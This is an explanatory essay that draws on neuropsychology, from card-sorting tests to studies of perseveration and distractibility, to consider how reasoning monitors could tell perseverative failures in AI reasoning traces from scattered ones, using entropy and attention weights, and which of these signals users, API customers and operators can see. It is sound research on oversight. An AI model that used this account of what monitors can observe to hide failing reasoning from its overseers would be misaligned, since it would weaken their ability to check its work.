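# Perseverative and scattered failures in AI reasoning: what neuropsychology implies for monitors

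## Two ways for reasoning to fail, and what a monitor can see

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before answering. This written working, called a reasoning trace, can run from a few lines to many pages. A reasoning monitor is a system that checks the trace, or the model's internal signals, as the model writes, and flags or corrects reasoning that has gone wrong.

Some reasoning failures look like opposites. In a perseverative failure, a model continues a line of work after the evidence has turned against it, or repeats itself without progress. In a scattered failure, it abandons a sound line of work without reason, or follows irrelevant material. The distinction comes from neuropsychology, the study of how brain injury and disease alter thought and behaviour, where clinicians have long separated patients who cannot give up a rule from patients who cannot keep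 following one. AI researchers have no established taxonomy along these lines. The pairing is an analogy and may turn out to be a poor one.

### One problem, two wrong turns

Here is a small arithmetic problem. A theatre sells 40 tickets for a total of £254. Adult tickets cost £8 and child tickets cost £5. The hall has 10 rows of seats. How many adult tickets did the theatre sell?

The answer is 18. Forty child tickets would bring in £200, which leaves £54 to explain, and each adult ticket adds £3. Here are two invented traces that miss it. In the equal-split trace, the model starts from a bad equation:

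> Say there are a adults and a children. Then 8a + 5a = 254, so 13a = 254 and a = 19.54. That isn't a whole number. Let me redo the division. 254 / 13 = 19.54. Round to 20. Check: 20 × 8 + 20 × 5 = 260, but the takings were 254. Something is off. Go back to 13a = 254. That gives 19.54 again, which is about 20. The answer is 20.

In the seating trace, it starts from a good one:

> If all 40 were child tickets, the takings would be 40 × 5 = 200. The real takings are 254, which is 54 more. Each adult ticket adds 3. Wait, the hall has 10 rows. 40 people in 10 rows is 4 to a row. Families sit together, so a row is probably 2 adults and 2 children. Ten rows with 2 adults each makes 20 adults. The answer is 20.

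Both traces end in the same wrong answer and are about the same length, so a monitor that scores only correctness, or only length, would rate them the same. But the model needs different help in each. Advice to try another approach would suit the equal-split trace, where the equation was wrong from the start. In the seating trace, the same advice given just before the word "Wait" would make the model abandon a method that needed only one more division to reach the answer.

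A monitor can't identify failing reasoning from its wording alone. Careful checking also produces phrases like "Let me redo the division" and "Something is off", and many useful corrections begin with "Wait". The monitor has to establish what the model did after writing such words, or find some signal in the model's internal activity.

### Tokens, entropy, hidden states and attention weights

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. It writes one token at a time. At each step it computes next-token probabilities, one for every token in its vocabulary, and the software uses them to pick a token, often by a weighted random draw. After "Each adult ticket adds", for instance, a model might give "3" a probability of 97% and divide the remaining 3% among thousands of other tokens.

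Entropy expresses in one number how spread out those probabilities are. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the usual formula:

$$H_t = -\sum_j P_t(j)\,\log P_t(j)$$

Here $P_t(j)$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $t$. With natural logarithms, a model that puts 99% on one token and 1% on another has an entropy of about 0.06, while an even split between two tokens gives 0.69. Entropy is typically low in stock phrases and simple sums, and it is high when the probability is spread across several continuations.

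Most tokens in a trace have low entropy. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports an 80th percentile of 0.672 across a million tokens of reasoning, just under the value for that two-way toss-up. It calls the tokens above this threshold "forking tokens" because they often lead to different branches of reasoning. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports a similar pattern: the lowest 60% of tokens contribute almost nothing to the total entropy, and the high-entropy tokens are mainly transition words. In the seating trace, "Wait" is the obvious candidate for a high-entropy token.

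So a jump in entropy might seem a ready-made alarm for scattered failure. It is a weaker alarm than it looks. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) shows that the single number mixes several choices: whether to write a connective or get on with the content, which connective to write, and which content. If $s$ is the total probability on connectives and formatting, the entropy splits as follows:

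$$H = h(s) + s\,H^{S} + (1-s)\,H^{C}$$

The term $h(s)$ is the uncertainty about whether a connective comes next, $H^S$ is the uncertainty among connectives, and $H^C$ is the uncertainty among content tokens. At one of the two positions the paper examines, the connective is uncertain but the content is almost fixed, with $H^C$ at 0.08. At the other, there is little uncertainty about connectives but much more about the content, with $H^C$ at 1.34. A spike in uncertainty at "Wait" could therefore mean either that the subtraction is in doubt or that "Wait" and "So" were both likely, with the next sum already settled.

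Averaging over a whole trace loses even more information. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* points out that a good path through several hard forks can score about the same as an easy path with none.

Probabilities are the last product of a long computation. Before them come the hidden states. A model consists of layers stacked one on another, and at each layer it computes, for each token, a long list of numbers that represents the token in its context. That list is the token's hidden state. Attention is the operation that carries information from one position to another. The model scores the available positions for relevance, converts the scores into attention weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted sum. *Machine Learning* (2025) writes the basic version like this:

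$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}\,h_j$$

Here $h_j$ is the hidden state at position $j$, $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight that position $i$ gives it, and $c_i$ is the mixture passed forward. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, compute each score from a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at the other. They then sum "value" vectors derived from the hidden states, rather than the hidden states themselves. They run many of these attention operations in parallel at every layer, so there are hundreds or thousands of attention weights between two tokens, and anyone who reports a single figure has decided how to combine them.

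The equal-split trace shows how these numbers could help a monitor. When the model works out 254 / 13 for the third time, it still hasn't used a fact it needs from the problem, that there were 40 tickets. If most of the attention weight falls on the model's own earlier line, "13a = 254", the weights would show that the model is attending mainly to its own output, which a monitor reading only the text would have to infer. Where the weights would fall is a guess that only measurement could confirm. The seating trace is harder to diagnose this way, because the irrelevant "10 rows" is also part of the problem.

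### Who can see which signal

Observers differ in which of these signals they can see. A user of a finished product sees whatever account of the reasoning the product displays, if any. An API customer, whose software sends requests to a model on the provider's machines, sees what the provider returns. The operator, who runs the model, can record everything.

API customers of two leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, never get the raw trace. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, the reasoning text that Claude models return is a summary written by a different model, and no setting returns the original. On the newest models, the reasoning field is empty by default. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning tokens, but it offers a summary on request and reports exactly how many reasoning tokens the model used. The Chinese developer DeepSeek returns the chain of thought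 in a field alongside the answer, according to its *Thinking Mode*.

Next-token probabilities are also hard to get. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes an error message from OpenAI's API for the GPT-5 series, according to which reasoning models do not support these probabilities. The forum post *GPT-5.1/5.2* describes how to get them for the answer by turning reasoning off, but this doesn't help anyone who wants to monitor the reasoning.

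| Signal | Reader of the answer | API customer | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Length of the trace | Seldom | Yes, as a token count or a bill | Yes |
| Text of the trace | Only what the product shows | Summary or nothing from Anthropic and OpenAI; full text from DeepSeek | Yes |
| Next-token probabilities and entropy within the trace | No | Refused for OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models | Yes |
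| Hidden states and attention weights | No | No | Yes |

A summary is a poor substitute for the trace when the failure is repetition. "Set up an equation, got 19.54, rounded to 20" is a fair summary of the equal-split trace, but it omits both returns to the same equation. The token count is still available, but length is one of the measures that don't distinguish the two traces.

Monitoring reasoning through attention weights therefore requires an operator's access to the model, which anyone running an open-weight model on their own machines also has. In *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume a defender inside the service who can read and alter the model's attention while it generates text. They object that most existing remedies cut long outputs short or react to surface repetition, and so cannot distinguish normal thinking from reasoning that has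 run out of control.

### The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test

Neuropsychologists cannot read a patient's reasoning either, and a low total score does not show what went wrong. Their best-known tool for this problem is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Esta Berg and David Grant devised in the 1940s to assess abstraction and the ability to change strategy.

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the examiner lays out four key cards: one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. The person then receives two packs of 64 response cards and has to match each card to one of the four, as *The Reliability of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test in Clinical Practice* (Kopp, Lange and Steinke, 2019) describes. The rule may be to match by colour, shape or number, but the examiner doesn't tell the person which one applies and says only "right" or "wrong" after each card.

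Suppose the next card shows two red crosses. It matches the red triangle by colour, the yellow crosses by shape, and the green stars by number, so the choice shows which rule the person is using. Some other cards are ambiguous. One red star matches the red triangle in both colour and number, so if the person makes that match and is told "right", the rule could still be either one. A shorter modified version of the test leaves these cards out.

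The first rule is to sort by colour. After ten correct sorts in a row, or six in the modified version, the examiner changes the rule without announcing it. *Poor Cognitive Flexibility in Eating Disorders* gives the full sequence for the standard version as colour, shape, number, and then the same three again. The run of ten shows that the person had found the rule and could apply it, so later errors are hard to blame on a failure to understand the task.

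The person then sorts by colour once more and hears "wrong". That first error is unavoidable, but the responses after it are informative. A person who keeps sorting by colour, card after card, is perseverating. Psychologists call the rule that currently guides someone's responses a set, and switching to another rule set-shifting. A person can also make the opposite error by sorting by shape, hearing "right", and then sorting the next card by something else. Kopp and colleagues define the two errors by the feedback that comes before them. A perseverative error is a failure to shift set after negative feedback, and a set-loss error is a failure to maintain set after positive feedback. Such definitions are harder to apply card by card than they sound, and Howlett and Moseley (2024), in *An improved diagrammatic procedure*, needed a decision tree to explain the standard scoring of perseveration.

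### From cards to models

The two traces resemble these failures. In the equal-split trace, the model gets two results, 19.54 and then £260, that are equivalent to being told "wrong", but it keeps its equation. In the seating trace, the model drops its method although nothing has gone wrong.

But the card test has advantages that a monitor lacks. The examiner knows which rule is in force and can classify every response, whereas a monitor seldom knows the answer to the problem the model is working on. The test also has only three possible rules, while there is no fixed list of ways to approach a word problem or a bug in a program. And nobody told the model it was right before it turned to the seating plan, so the seating trace contains something that looks like a set-loss error but doesn't meet the clinical definition.

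It is still unclear whether the clinical distinction between perseverating and losing the rule carries over to reasoning models, and whether attention weights can reveal which of the two is happening. A yes to one question does not guarantee a yes to the other. The distinction could be clear in the text of traces but not show up in the weights. A monitor could also use the weights to sort traces reliably into groups that match neither clinical term.

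The word "attention" causes confusion because it means different things in the two fields. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, describes psychological attention as the flexible control of limited computational resources, and says its relation to the machine-learning tool is not always clear. In a transformer, attention is the weighted sum described above. According to *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), a transformer spreads its attention over the text without the capacity limit that causes inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in a task miss something in plain view.

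## Perseveration and the failure to shift

Perseveration is repeating a response, or keeping to a rule, when it is no longer appropriate. *We Move or Are We Moved?* traces the word to Neisser, who used it in 1895, and notes that researchers still disagree about how to classify the behaviour. Fondation Alzheimer quotes the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, whose definition includes "continuance of the same behavior despite repeated failures or clear reasons for stopping".

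Repetition therefore counts as perseveration only if something has given the person a reason to stop. *Cognitive mechanisms underlying perseveration on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test* (Manoussaki, 2002) adds that the person must have other options, and that the repetition need not be excessive. Sorting two or three more cards by colour can be perseveration, even though practising the same scale a hundred times usually isn't.

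### Persistence, habit, stereotypy and rumination

Persistence means continuing with something difficult while there is still reason to think it may work. An observer who doesn't know the reasons may be unable to tell it from perseveration. The terminology adds to the confusion. In *The rat's not for turning*, Nilsson, Alsiö and colleagues (2015) use "perseverance", ordinarily a word of praise, for the failure to stop making a choice that used to bring a reward.

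People may also repeat a choice because they picked a strategy beforehand and follow it every time. *Executive function in high-functioning autism* raises this possibility for a gambling task in which participants with more repetitive symptoms decided faster when the options were presented as losses. According to the paper, such behaviour probably does not fit any of the usual forms of perseveration.

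A habit is a response that a familiar situation triggers with little thought. Nilsson and colleagues point out that habits are useful because they allow quick responses and free the mind for other things. A habitual response becomes perseveration only if it continues after circumstances have changed. Many researchers go further and treat perseveration as habit that has grown too strong. If they are right, more practice with a rule should make people cling to it harder.

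Manoussaki tested this prediction by varying how many correct sorts people had to make in a row before the rule changed. In the first experiment, 20 healthy people made fewer perseverative errors after runs of 15 than after runs of 10 or 5. Twenty people with brain injuries made more errors after runs of 15 than after runs of 10, as the habit account predicts. But when those who never completed a run were excluded, the results resembled those of the healthy group. Everyone had taken all three versions, so practice could have affected the scores. A second experiment, with separate groups, found no difference. Two more, using only cards that matched one rule at a time, again found fewer errors after the longer runs. The groups were small, but on balance the results count against the habit account. Manoussaki suggests that perseveration increases when feedback is ambiguous and people have not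 learned the rule well.

Stereotypy is repetitive and often idiosyncratic behaviour, such as rocking, that doesn't depend on a task having changed. *We Move or Are We Moved?* reports that an examiner can trigger one kind of perseveration, for instance by moving the patient's limb or asking for a drawing, which gives a practical way to distinguish it from stereotypy.

Rumination is going over the same worries or regrets again and again, as when someone lies awake over a quarrel. It is defined by its distressing subject and need not involve failing to answer a question. By contrast, someone who has just described a quarrel and then answers "the quarrel" when asked about lunch is perseverating.

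### Hard cases

When the examiner silently changes the rule from colour to shape, the next sort by colour is an unavoidable error, because all the feedback so far has favoured colour. *Shared cognitive mechanisms of hypnotizability with executive functioning and information salience* describes standard scoring, in which a perseverative error is an incorrect response that would have been correct under the previous rule. Read literally, that definition includes this first error. Kopp, Al-Hafez and Steinke (2023), in *Habits, Goals, and Behavioral Signs of Cognitive Perseveration on Wisconsin Card-Sorting Tasks*, would exclude it because they count an error as perseverative only when recent outcomes require a switch.

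The second wrong sort is harder to judge, because someone who doesn't know that the rule can change might suspect a slip and try colour once more. After three or four more cards, that explanation is no longer plausible. The literal count can also include more unavoidable errors for people who complete more categories. Someone who completes all six goes through five rule changes and can make five of these errors, compared with one for someone who completes only one category.

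A deliberate recheck repeats an action to learn something. In the equal-split trace, the first repeat of the division is reasonable, because a slip would explain the odd result. But the second division gives the same figure, and then the takings come out wrong too, so the error is probably in the equation. If the model repeats the division after that, the repetition is perseverative, because the model can learn nothing more from it.

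When a scientist keeps to an unpopular hypothesis that later proves correct, whether this was perseveration depends on the evidence available at the time. Unpopularity is at most weak evidence against a hypothesis, and a scientist who can explain the awkward results and say what would refute the hypothesis is persisting. If the scientist ignored strong contrary results and simply repeated the claim, the conduct was still perseverative, and the hypothesis was right by luck.

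Awareness of the error doesn't rule out perseveration either. Manoussaki reports that many people who perseverate on the card test can name the other sorting rules, and that many indicate a response is wrong while they are making it. Konow and Pribram studied a patient who recognised mistakes in a simple drawing task but could not use that knowledge to draw better. Likewise, in the equal-split trace, the model writes "Something is off" and then returns to its equation.

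### Movements that will not end and plans that will not change

*Two Kinds of Motor Perseveration in Massive Injury of the Frontal Lobes* (Luria, 1965) describes two women with large frontal tumours who repeated themselves in different ways. When Luria asked the younger, a 42-year-old factory worker, to draw a single circle, she drew loop after loop and could not stop. Yet she had no trouble moving from one task to another. When asked for two crosses and a circle, she drew all three, but with many extra strokes.

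The other woman, aged 56, showed no such compulsive movements. She drew a square on request, then kept drawing squares when Luria asked for a circle or a cross. Later she got stuck on letters. When Luria gave her the outline of a triangle and guided her hand along it, she filled it with letters. A thirty-minute break didn't help. At one point she said "Not that", tried again and wrote another row of letters.

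Luria called the factory worker's problem "efferent" perseveration, after the nerve pathways that carry commands out to the muscles. Her plan of action was intact, but she could not stop a movement once she had begun it. The older woman could stop a movement but could not replace the plan. Luria called this inertia of the programme of action. The two cases show that these problems can occur separately, but two patients with massive tumours cannot show which brain region does what.

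The classification that most later researchers cite comes from Sandson and Albert, who in 1984 divided perseveration into three types:

- *Stuck-in-set perseveration* is keeping to a category or framework that no longer applies, such as continuing to sort by colour after the rule has changed.
- *Recurrent perseveration* is the unintended return of an earlier response when something new calls for a different one.
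- *Continuous perseveration* is prolonging or repeating an action without a break, as the factory worker did with her loops.

Allison (1966), in *Perseveration as a Sign of Diffuse and Focal Brain Damage*, gives many examples that fit the recurrent type. He observed perseveration in 16 of 24 patients whose brain damage had disturbed their language. After naming a fountain pen, one patient called a watch a pen for telling the time. Another, prompted with "January, February", continued with "Wednesday", then laughed and shook her head. No patient perseverated on every test, and 11 of the 16 perseverated only on tasks that relied on speech and language.

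The types can be hard to tell apart in practice. Luria's patient who kept drawing squares might have been stuck in a plan, or might have been repeating an earlier response at each new request. Researchers also disagree about the anatomy. Sandson and Albert associated continuous perseveration mainly with damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help control movement, whereas *Perseveration Found in a Human Drawing Task* cites evidence linking it to damage in the right hemisphere.

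Brain scans give some support for separating two of the types. In 2005, researchers compared card-sorting errors with blood flow in the brains of 72 elderly people and dementia patients. Those who made more stuck-in-set errors tended to have less blood flow in the upper front part of the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead. Recurrent errors were associated with reduced flow in the left parietal lobe, further back, but not with prefrontal flow. The researchers suggested that stuck-in-set errors are the true sign of frontal trouble. That is a strong conclusion to draw from correlations, since dementia damages many regions at once and poor blood flow in one may simply accompany poor function in another.

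Another study, of 77 patients with disease in the deeper parts of the brain, also found that recurrent errors formed a separate statistical group. But stuck-in-set errors were associated with intrusions, which are wrong items that slip into an answer, and with poor scores on most other tests, including tests of memory. In those patients, stuck-in-set errors looked more like a sign of general decline than of one specific fault.

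The term "perseverative failure" covers both a model that keeps a refuted approach and a model that repeats itself without progress. The first resembles stuck-in-set perseveration. A model that prints the same sentence until it runs out of space looks more like Luria's factory worker. If these failures follow the clinical pattern, the two may have different causes and need different remedies.

### Milner's surgical patients

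Perseveration features in accounts of the frontal lobes largely because of the work of Brenda Milner at the Montreal Neurological Institute. Her patients had parts of the brain removed, mostly to treat epilepsy. Kolb (2022) explains in *Brenda Milner* that the surgeons drew diagrams of what they had removed, so Milner knew fairly precisely where the damage was, even without modern scanners.

In Milner's 1963 study, *Effects of Different Brain Lesions on Card Sorting*, 71 patients took the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test before and after surgery, and another 23 took it long after their operations, according to Martínez Toledo and Cuesta Torres. Nyhus and Barceló list 25 patients with damage to the dorsolateral frontal cortex, the upper outer part of the frontal lobe, in *The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test and the cognitive assessment of prefrontal executive functions* (2009). The comparison groups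 were 8 patients with orbitotemporal damage (the underside of the frontal lobe together with the temporal lobe), 14 with parietal damage and 46 with temporal damage. The study had no healthy controls.

Kolb reproduces average scores from Milner's 1964 account. A category is a run of ten correct sorts, and the maximum is six categories.

| Area removed | Categories before surgery | Categories after | Total errors before | Total errors after |
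|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsolateral frontal | 3.3 | 1.4 | 54.9 | 73.2 |
| Orbitofrontal and temporal | 5.3 | 4.9 | 24.7 | 27.6 |
| Posterior cortex | 4.5 | 4.6 | 39.8 | 31.0 |

After surgery, the dorsolateral patients made errors on more than half of the 128 cards. They had also performed worst before surgery, perhaps because their epilepsy already disturbed the same region. Kolb describes this impairment as small and non-significant, although his table marks the difference in errors as significant. The change within each group is therefore better evidence than the gap between the groups after surgery. It supports the same conclusion, since the dorsolateral patients completed about two fewer categories than before, while the others hardly changed.

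Milner gave more weight to the type of error than to the total. Dorsolateral patients made more perseverative errors than the other groups, but the groups did not differ significantly in non-perseverative errors. She concluded that the patients completed few categories because they perseverated, not because they were easily distracted. However, the count of non-perseverative errors is weaker evidence against distractibility than it seems, because a patient who keeps sorting by the old rule has fewer cards left on which to make other errors.

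Milner also addressed two simpler explanations, which Martínez Toledo and Cuesta Torres summarise. The first was that the size of the damage mattered more than its location, but the 5 dorsolateral patients with the smallest removals still did worse than the 12 other patients with the largest. The second was that some patients had sorted so quickly that they might not have been trying, but slower patients produced the same results. Later research cast doubt on whether the test specifically detects frontal damage. Even for Milner's own patients, it remains unclear what stopped them from changing rules.

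### Why a shift can fail

*Contrasting mechanisms of impaired attentional set-shifting in patients with frontal lobe damage* (Owen, Roberts and colleagues, 1993) describes a set as a predisposition, learned through feedback, to attend to one feature of what a person sees, such as colour. Set-shifting is the change to another rule. The person has to notice that the old rule no longer works, let go of it and take up a new one, and can fail at any of these steps.

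Manoussaki lists four possible reasons people perseverate on the card test. They might not see the alternatives, but this is unlikely because many can name them. They might be unable to release their attention from the old rule, which is the usual explanation. They might also be unable to generate a new response, or unable to use the examiner's feedback. To test one version of the feedback explanation, Manoussaki measured the skin's sweat response to the words "right" and "wrong" in 26 healthy people. Those who perseverated a lot reacted no less than those who didn't, so a weak emotional reaction is probably not the cause, at least in healthy people. *Impaired cognitive flexibility and disrupted cognitive cerebellum in degenerative cerebellar ataxias* also attributes perseverative errors to more than one fault, one in switching sets and one in detecting errors.

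A failure to shift can also come from learned irrelevance, in which past experience that a feature means nothing makes it harder to learn that it now matters. Suppose a car's fuel light has flickered at random for years and a mechanic then repairs it. The driver, who has learned to ignore the light, runs out of petrol even though he isn't clinging to any other instrument.

On the card test, learned irrelevance and perseveration can produce the same wrong sorts, and therefore the same score for perseverative errors. Suppose the rule changes from colour to shape after twenty cards on which shape was irrelevant. One person keeps sorting by colour because they cannot disengage from it. Another can disengage from colour but has learned to ignore shape, so they return to colour for lack of a better option.

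### Taking one feature away

Owen and colleagues found a way to separate the two causes. They showed people two patterns on a screen, one of them correct, and had them point to one. The computer then displayed "correct" or "wrong". Six correct choices in a row led to the next stage, and the test ended early if a person failed to reach that mark within 50 trials. The stages, with shape as the first relevant feature, went like this:

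1. Two shapes appear, and one of them is correct.
2. The other shape becomes correct.
3. Lines join the shapes. Shape still decides, and the lines mean nothing.
4. The correct shape changes again.
5. New shapes and new lines appear, but shape still decides. This is an intra-dimensional shift, a change of examples within the same feature.
6. The correct shape changes.
7. A different feature decides. This is the extra-dimensional shift, which corresponds to a rule change on the card test.
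8. The correct choice within the new feature changes.

In an ordinary version of the test, the lines would become relevant at stage 7 while the shapes stayed on the screen. A person could then fail because they were still drawn to the shapes or because they still treated the lines as irrelevant. Owen and colleagues replaced one feature with a new one at stage 7, and every participant took the test twice, with different features each time.

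| | Perseveration condition | Learned-irrelevance condition |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant feature before the shift | Shape | Colour |
| Irrelevant feature before the shift | Lines | Number |
| Feature taken away | Lines | Colour |
| New feature brought in | Solidity (filled or unfilled) | Size |
| Relevant feature after the shift | Solidity | Number |
| Possible obstacle | Shape is still there to cling to | Number has a history of being irrelevant |

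Participants in the perseveration condition could not have learned to ignore solidity, because it was new to them, and the learned-irrelevance condition removed colour so that they could not keep responding to it. The features in the table are examples. The researchers varied most of them between participants so that the results would not depend on, say, colour being easier to notice than shape.

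The study tested 18 patients who had undergone frontal lobe surgery, 49 people with Parkinson's disease and 25 healthy controls. Of the Parkinson's patients, 26 had not yet received medication and 23 were taking L-dopa, a drug that makes up for the loss of the chemical messenger dopamine. The groups did not differ significantly at the intra-dimensional shift, so the patients could learn the task and apply a rule to new examples, but the groups did differ at the extra-dimensional shift.

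Frontal patients averaged 13.6 errors in the perseveration condition, against 6.8 for controls. In the learned-irrelevance condition they averaged 3.4 against 2.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Medicated Parkinson's patients showed the opposite pattern, making between 6 and 7 errors in both conditions, which is similar to controls in the perseveration condition but well above them in the learned-irrelevance condition. Unmedicated Parkinson's patients did worse than controls in both, with 10.9 errors in the perseveration condition.

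The frontal and medicated groups each have trouble where the other does not, a contrast neuropsychologists call a double dissociation. A difference in how hard the conditions were, or in how ill the groups were, would not easily explain it. Age doesn't explain the frontal result either, because the frontal patients were on average about 19 years younger than the controls, and the researchers adjusted for age.

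The study's findings on L-dopa are less certain. Owen and colleagues suggest that the drug protects patients from perseveration but does not reduce learned irrelevance. Medicated patients perseverated less even though they generally had more advanced disease, so disease severity alone would hardly explain the difference. But the study did not assign the drug at random or test the same patients with and without it.

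The design also doesn't fully separate perseveration from a person's response to novelty. The new feature is the right one to follow in the perseveration condition and the wrong one in the learned-irrelevance condition. Someone slow to explore anything new would therefore do badly in the first and well in the second, even without clinging to the old feature. Someone drawn to novelty would show the opposite pattern. The error counts also include stage 8, where a person has to reverse a choice within a feature, which is a different task from leaving that feature for another.

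The timing of errors does not easily solve these problems. Researchers often treat errors soon after a change as perseverative and later ones as a sign of slow learning. Nilsson and colleagues object to this for reversal learning, where an animal chooses between two stimuli and the rewarded one changes. The animal may still be drawn to the previously rewarded stimulus, or may still avoid the previously unrewarded one. This avoidance, called learned non-reward, differs from learned irrelevance because the stimulus had reliably gone unrewarded rather than being uninformative. Both stimuli are present throughout, so either obstacle can cause errors early or late.

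In the equal-split trace, it is similarly unclear whether the old equation is holding the model back or the model is failing to treat the 40 tickets as useful. An operator could test this with a version of Owen's substitution, replacing the equation and the work built on it with a plain note that the first attempt failed, then letting the model continue. If the model then used the 40 tickets, the old equation was probably the obstacle. If it still left them out, a prompt pointing to them might help more. The parallel is loose, because Owen's participants had learned over many trials that a feature was irrelevant, whereas nothing in the trace had taught the model to ignore the 40 tickets.

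## Distractibility and the loss of a working rule

In the seating trace, the model leaves a sound method and starts thinking about rows of seats, which most people would call distraction. But a stray sort on the card test can have at least four causes, one of which is good reasoning.

Suppose someone who has been sorting cards correctly by shape puts the next card on the pile that matches by number. A slamming door may have distracted them, so they put the card down without looking. They may have lost track of the rule. They may have been guessing all along and got the earlier cards right by luck. Or the examiner may have changed the rule without saying so and called their last sort by shape "wrong", so it made sense to try number.

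| | What happens | How traditional scoring counts the error |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | An irrelevant stimulus draws the person off the task | Depends on where the card lands |
| Set loss | The person drops a rule straight after hearing "right" | Usually as non-perseverative |
| Random responding | The choice has nothing to do with the feedback | Mostly as non-perseverative |
| Orderly search | After hearing "wrong", the person tries a new rule that also turns out to be wrong | As non-perseverative |

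Set-loss errors are usually non-perseverative, but people sometimes slip back to an old rule. Suppose the rule has changed from colour to shape, and a person who has learned the new rule sorts one card by colour. Standard scoring counts the error as perseverative because colour was the previous rule. Under the feedback definition it is also a set-loss error, because the person had just heard "right" for sorting by shape.

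### Capture by irrelevant sounds

Capture is a cause of errors, whereas the other three are patterns in what people do. A slammed door might cause a set loss, a wild guess or no error at all. The card test is a poor way to measure capture, since the irrelevant features are printed on every card and each is relevant at some other point in the test. Capture is easier to study in a task where the rule never changes.

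Chao and Knight (1995), in *Human prefrontal lesions increase distractibility to irrelevant sensory inputs*, used a task of this kind. People heard an everyday sound, held it briefly in memory and judged whether a second sound was identical. The study compared healthy controls with patients who had damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, or the rear of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. Prefrontal damage made people more distractible. Chao and Knight (1998), in *Contribution of human prefrontal cortex to delay performance*, used the same-or-different task again with patients with dorsolateral prefrontal damage and controls of similar age.

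A patient who is easily distracted by sounds might also have trouble holding on to a sorting rule. Knight, Staines and colleagues (1999) argue that the prefrontal cortex holds back sensory signals entering the brain's primary sensory regions and, in parallel, boosts activity in the association cortex, which combines information from the senses. Working memory, the short-term store that would hold a sorting rule, depends on that boost. If they are right, prefrontal damage could let more noise in and also weaken the patient's hold on the rule. Capture and set loss would then often occur in the same patients, even though they are different problems.

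### Three kinds of error in one score

Clinicians usually report perseverative errors and group all other errors as non-perseverative. Barceló (2001), in *Does the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test Measure Prefontral Function*, objects that this second group combines errors from a healthy process with errors from unhealthy ones.

When the rule changes from colour to something else, the first "wrong" rules out colour and leaves shape and number. Nothing tells the person which of the two is correct, so even an ideal sorter picks the wrong one half the time. Barceló calls that wrong pick an efficient error if the person then finds the right rule and keeps to it for the rest of the series. He calls failures to keep to a rule random errors. That name is loose, because it covers both someone who lost the rule once and someone who guessed throughout. Nyhus and Barceló later called these distraction errors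 and related them to set loss, although the score alone can't show that anything distracted the person.

Combining efficient and random errors into one count of non-perseverative errors can make very different people look alike. On a test with 36 rule changes, a healthy person who searches perfectly would make about 18 efficient errors and no random ones. A patient who perseverates spends less time searching and might make only 8 efficient errors, but also make 10 random errors by losing the rule, for the same total.

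This is another reason to doubt Milner's conclusion, based partly on non-perseverative errors, that her frontal patients were not especially distractible. But the objection is weaker for the standard test, which has at most five rule changes. An ideal sorter makes only two or three efficient errors in total after those changes, too few to hide a large number of set losses.

 

The standard test also has a score for set loss, called failure to maintain set. It counts losses only after five or more correct sorts, because ambiguous cards make it hard to tell any earlier which rule the person is following. Nyhus and Barceló point out that it therefore misses losses soon after a rule change, which are frequent even in healthy young adults. Of the 20 studies and reviews of patients with brain damage that they list, only four report the score, and none of the four found a difference between groups.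 Either the patients in those studies kept following the rule as well as the comparison groups did, or the score missed most of their lapses.

### A test with no ambiguous cards

To separate these errors, Barceló and his colleagues built a computer version called the Madrid Card Sorting Test. He estimated that almost a third of responses in the original test fit more than one rule. The Madrid version drops the cards that allow such ambiguous responses, leaving 24 of the 64 possible designs (Caso and Cooper, 2020, *A neurally plausible schema-theoretic approach to modelling cognitive dysfunction and neurophysiological markers*). Each remaining card shares one feature with each of three key cards and none with the fourth, so every response shows which rule the person is following, if any.

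Participants learn the three possible rules beforehand and practise for five minutes, so they can't fail just because they don't know what the rules might be. They then sort 36 series of cards, hearing a high or low tone after each card to mean "right" or "wrong". Each series varies from six to nine cards so that participants can't predict the next rule change. Healthy people normally find the new rule by the second or third card.

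In a 2002 study, Barceló and Robert Knight compared 6 stroke patients with 8 older and 50 young healthy people. Each patient's stroke had damaged the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. The patients made more perseverative errors than the controls, as expected from Milner's work. But when the researchers counted efficient errors separately, they found that the patients also made more random errors than the controls, and about twice as many random errors as perseverative ones. Barceló describes the patients' choice of rule as constantly shifting. He suggests that when frontal patients complete few categories, it may more often be because they lost track of the rule than because they got stuck on an old one.

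Six patients are too few to settle that. The study also had no patients with damage elsewhere in the brain, so it can't show that random errors are specific to frontal damage. And the two-to-one ratio partly reflects how many chances patients had to make each kind of error. In a series of six to nine cards, someone who finds the new rule quickly has several chances to lose it again but only one or two to perseverate.

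### Different brain responses to the two errors

In a 1999 study, Barceló had already looked for a difference between these errors in young, healthy volunteers. He recorded event-related potentials, the changes in scalp voltage that follow an event such as the appearance of a card. A single response is too faint to read, so researchers average many. The average means little if the trials involve different mental processes, so he separated efficient errors from random ones.

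He compared perseverative errors with efficient errors because both are wrong sorts early in a series, but the person has changed rule only in an efficient error. For random errors, he compared wrong sorts on the last card of a series with correct sorts.

Relative to their comparisons, perseverative errors came with a weaker early response over visual areas at the back of the head and a weaker P2 (a positive wave about 200 milliseconds after the card appears) over the prefrontal area. Random errors, relative to theirs, came with a stronger P2 over the front and centre of the head.

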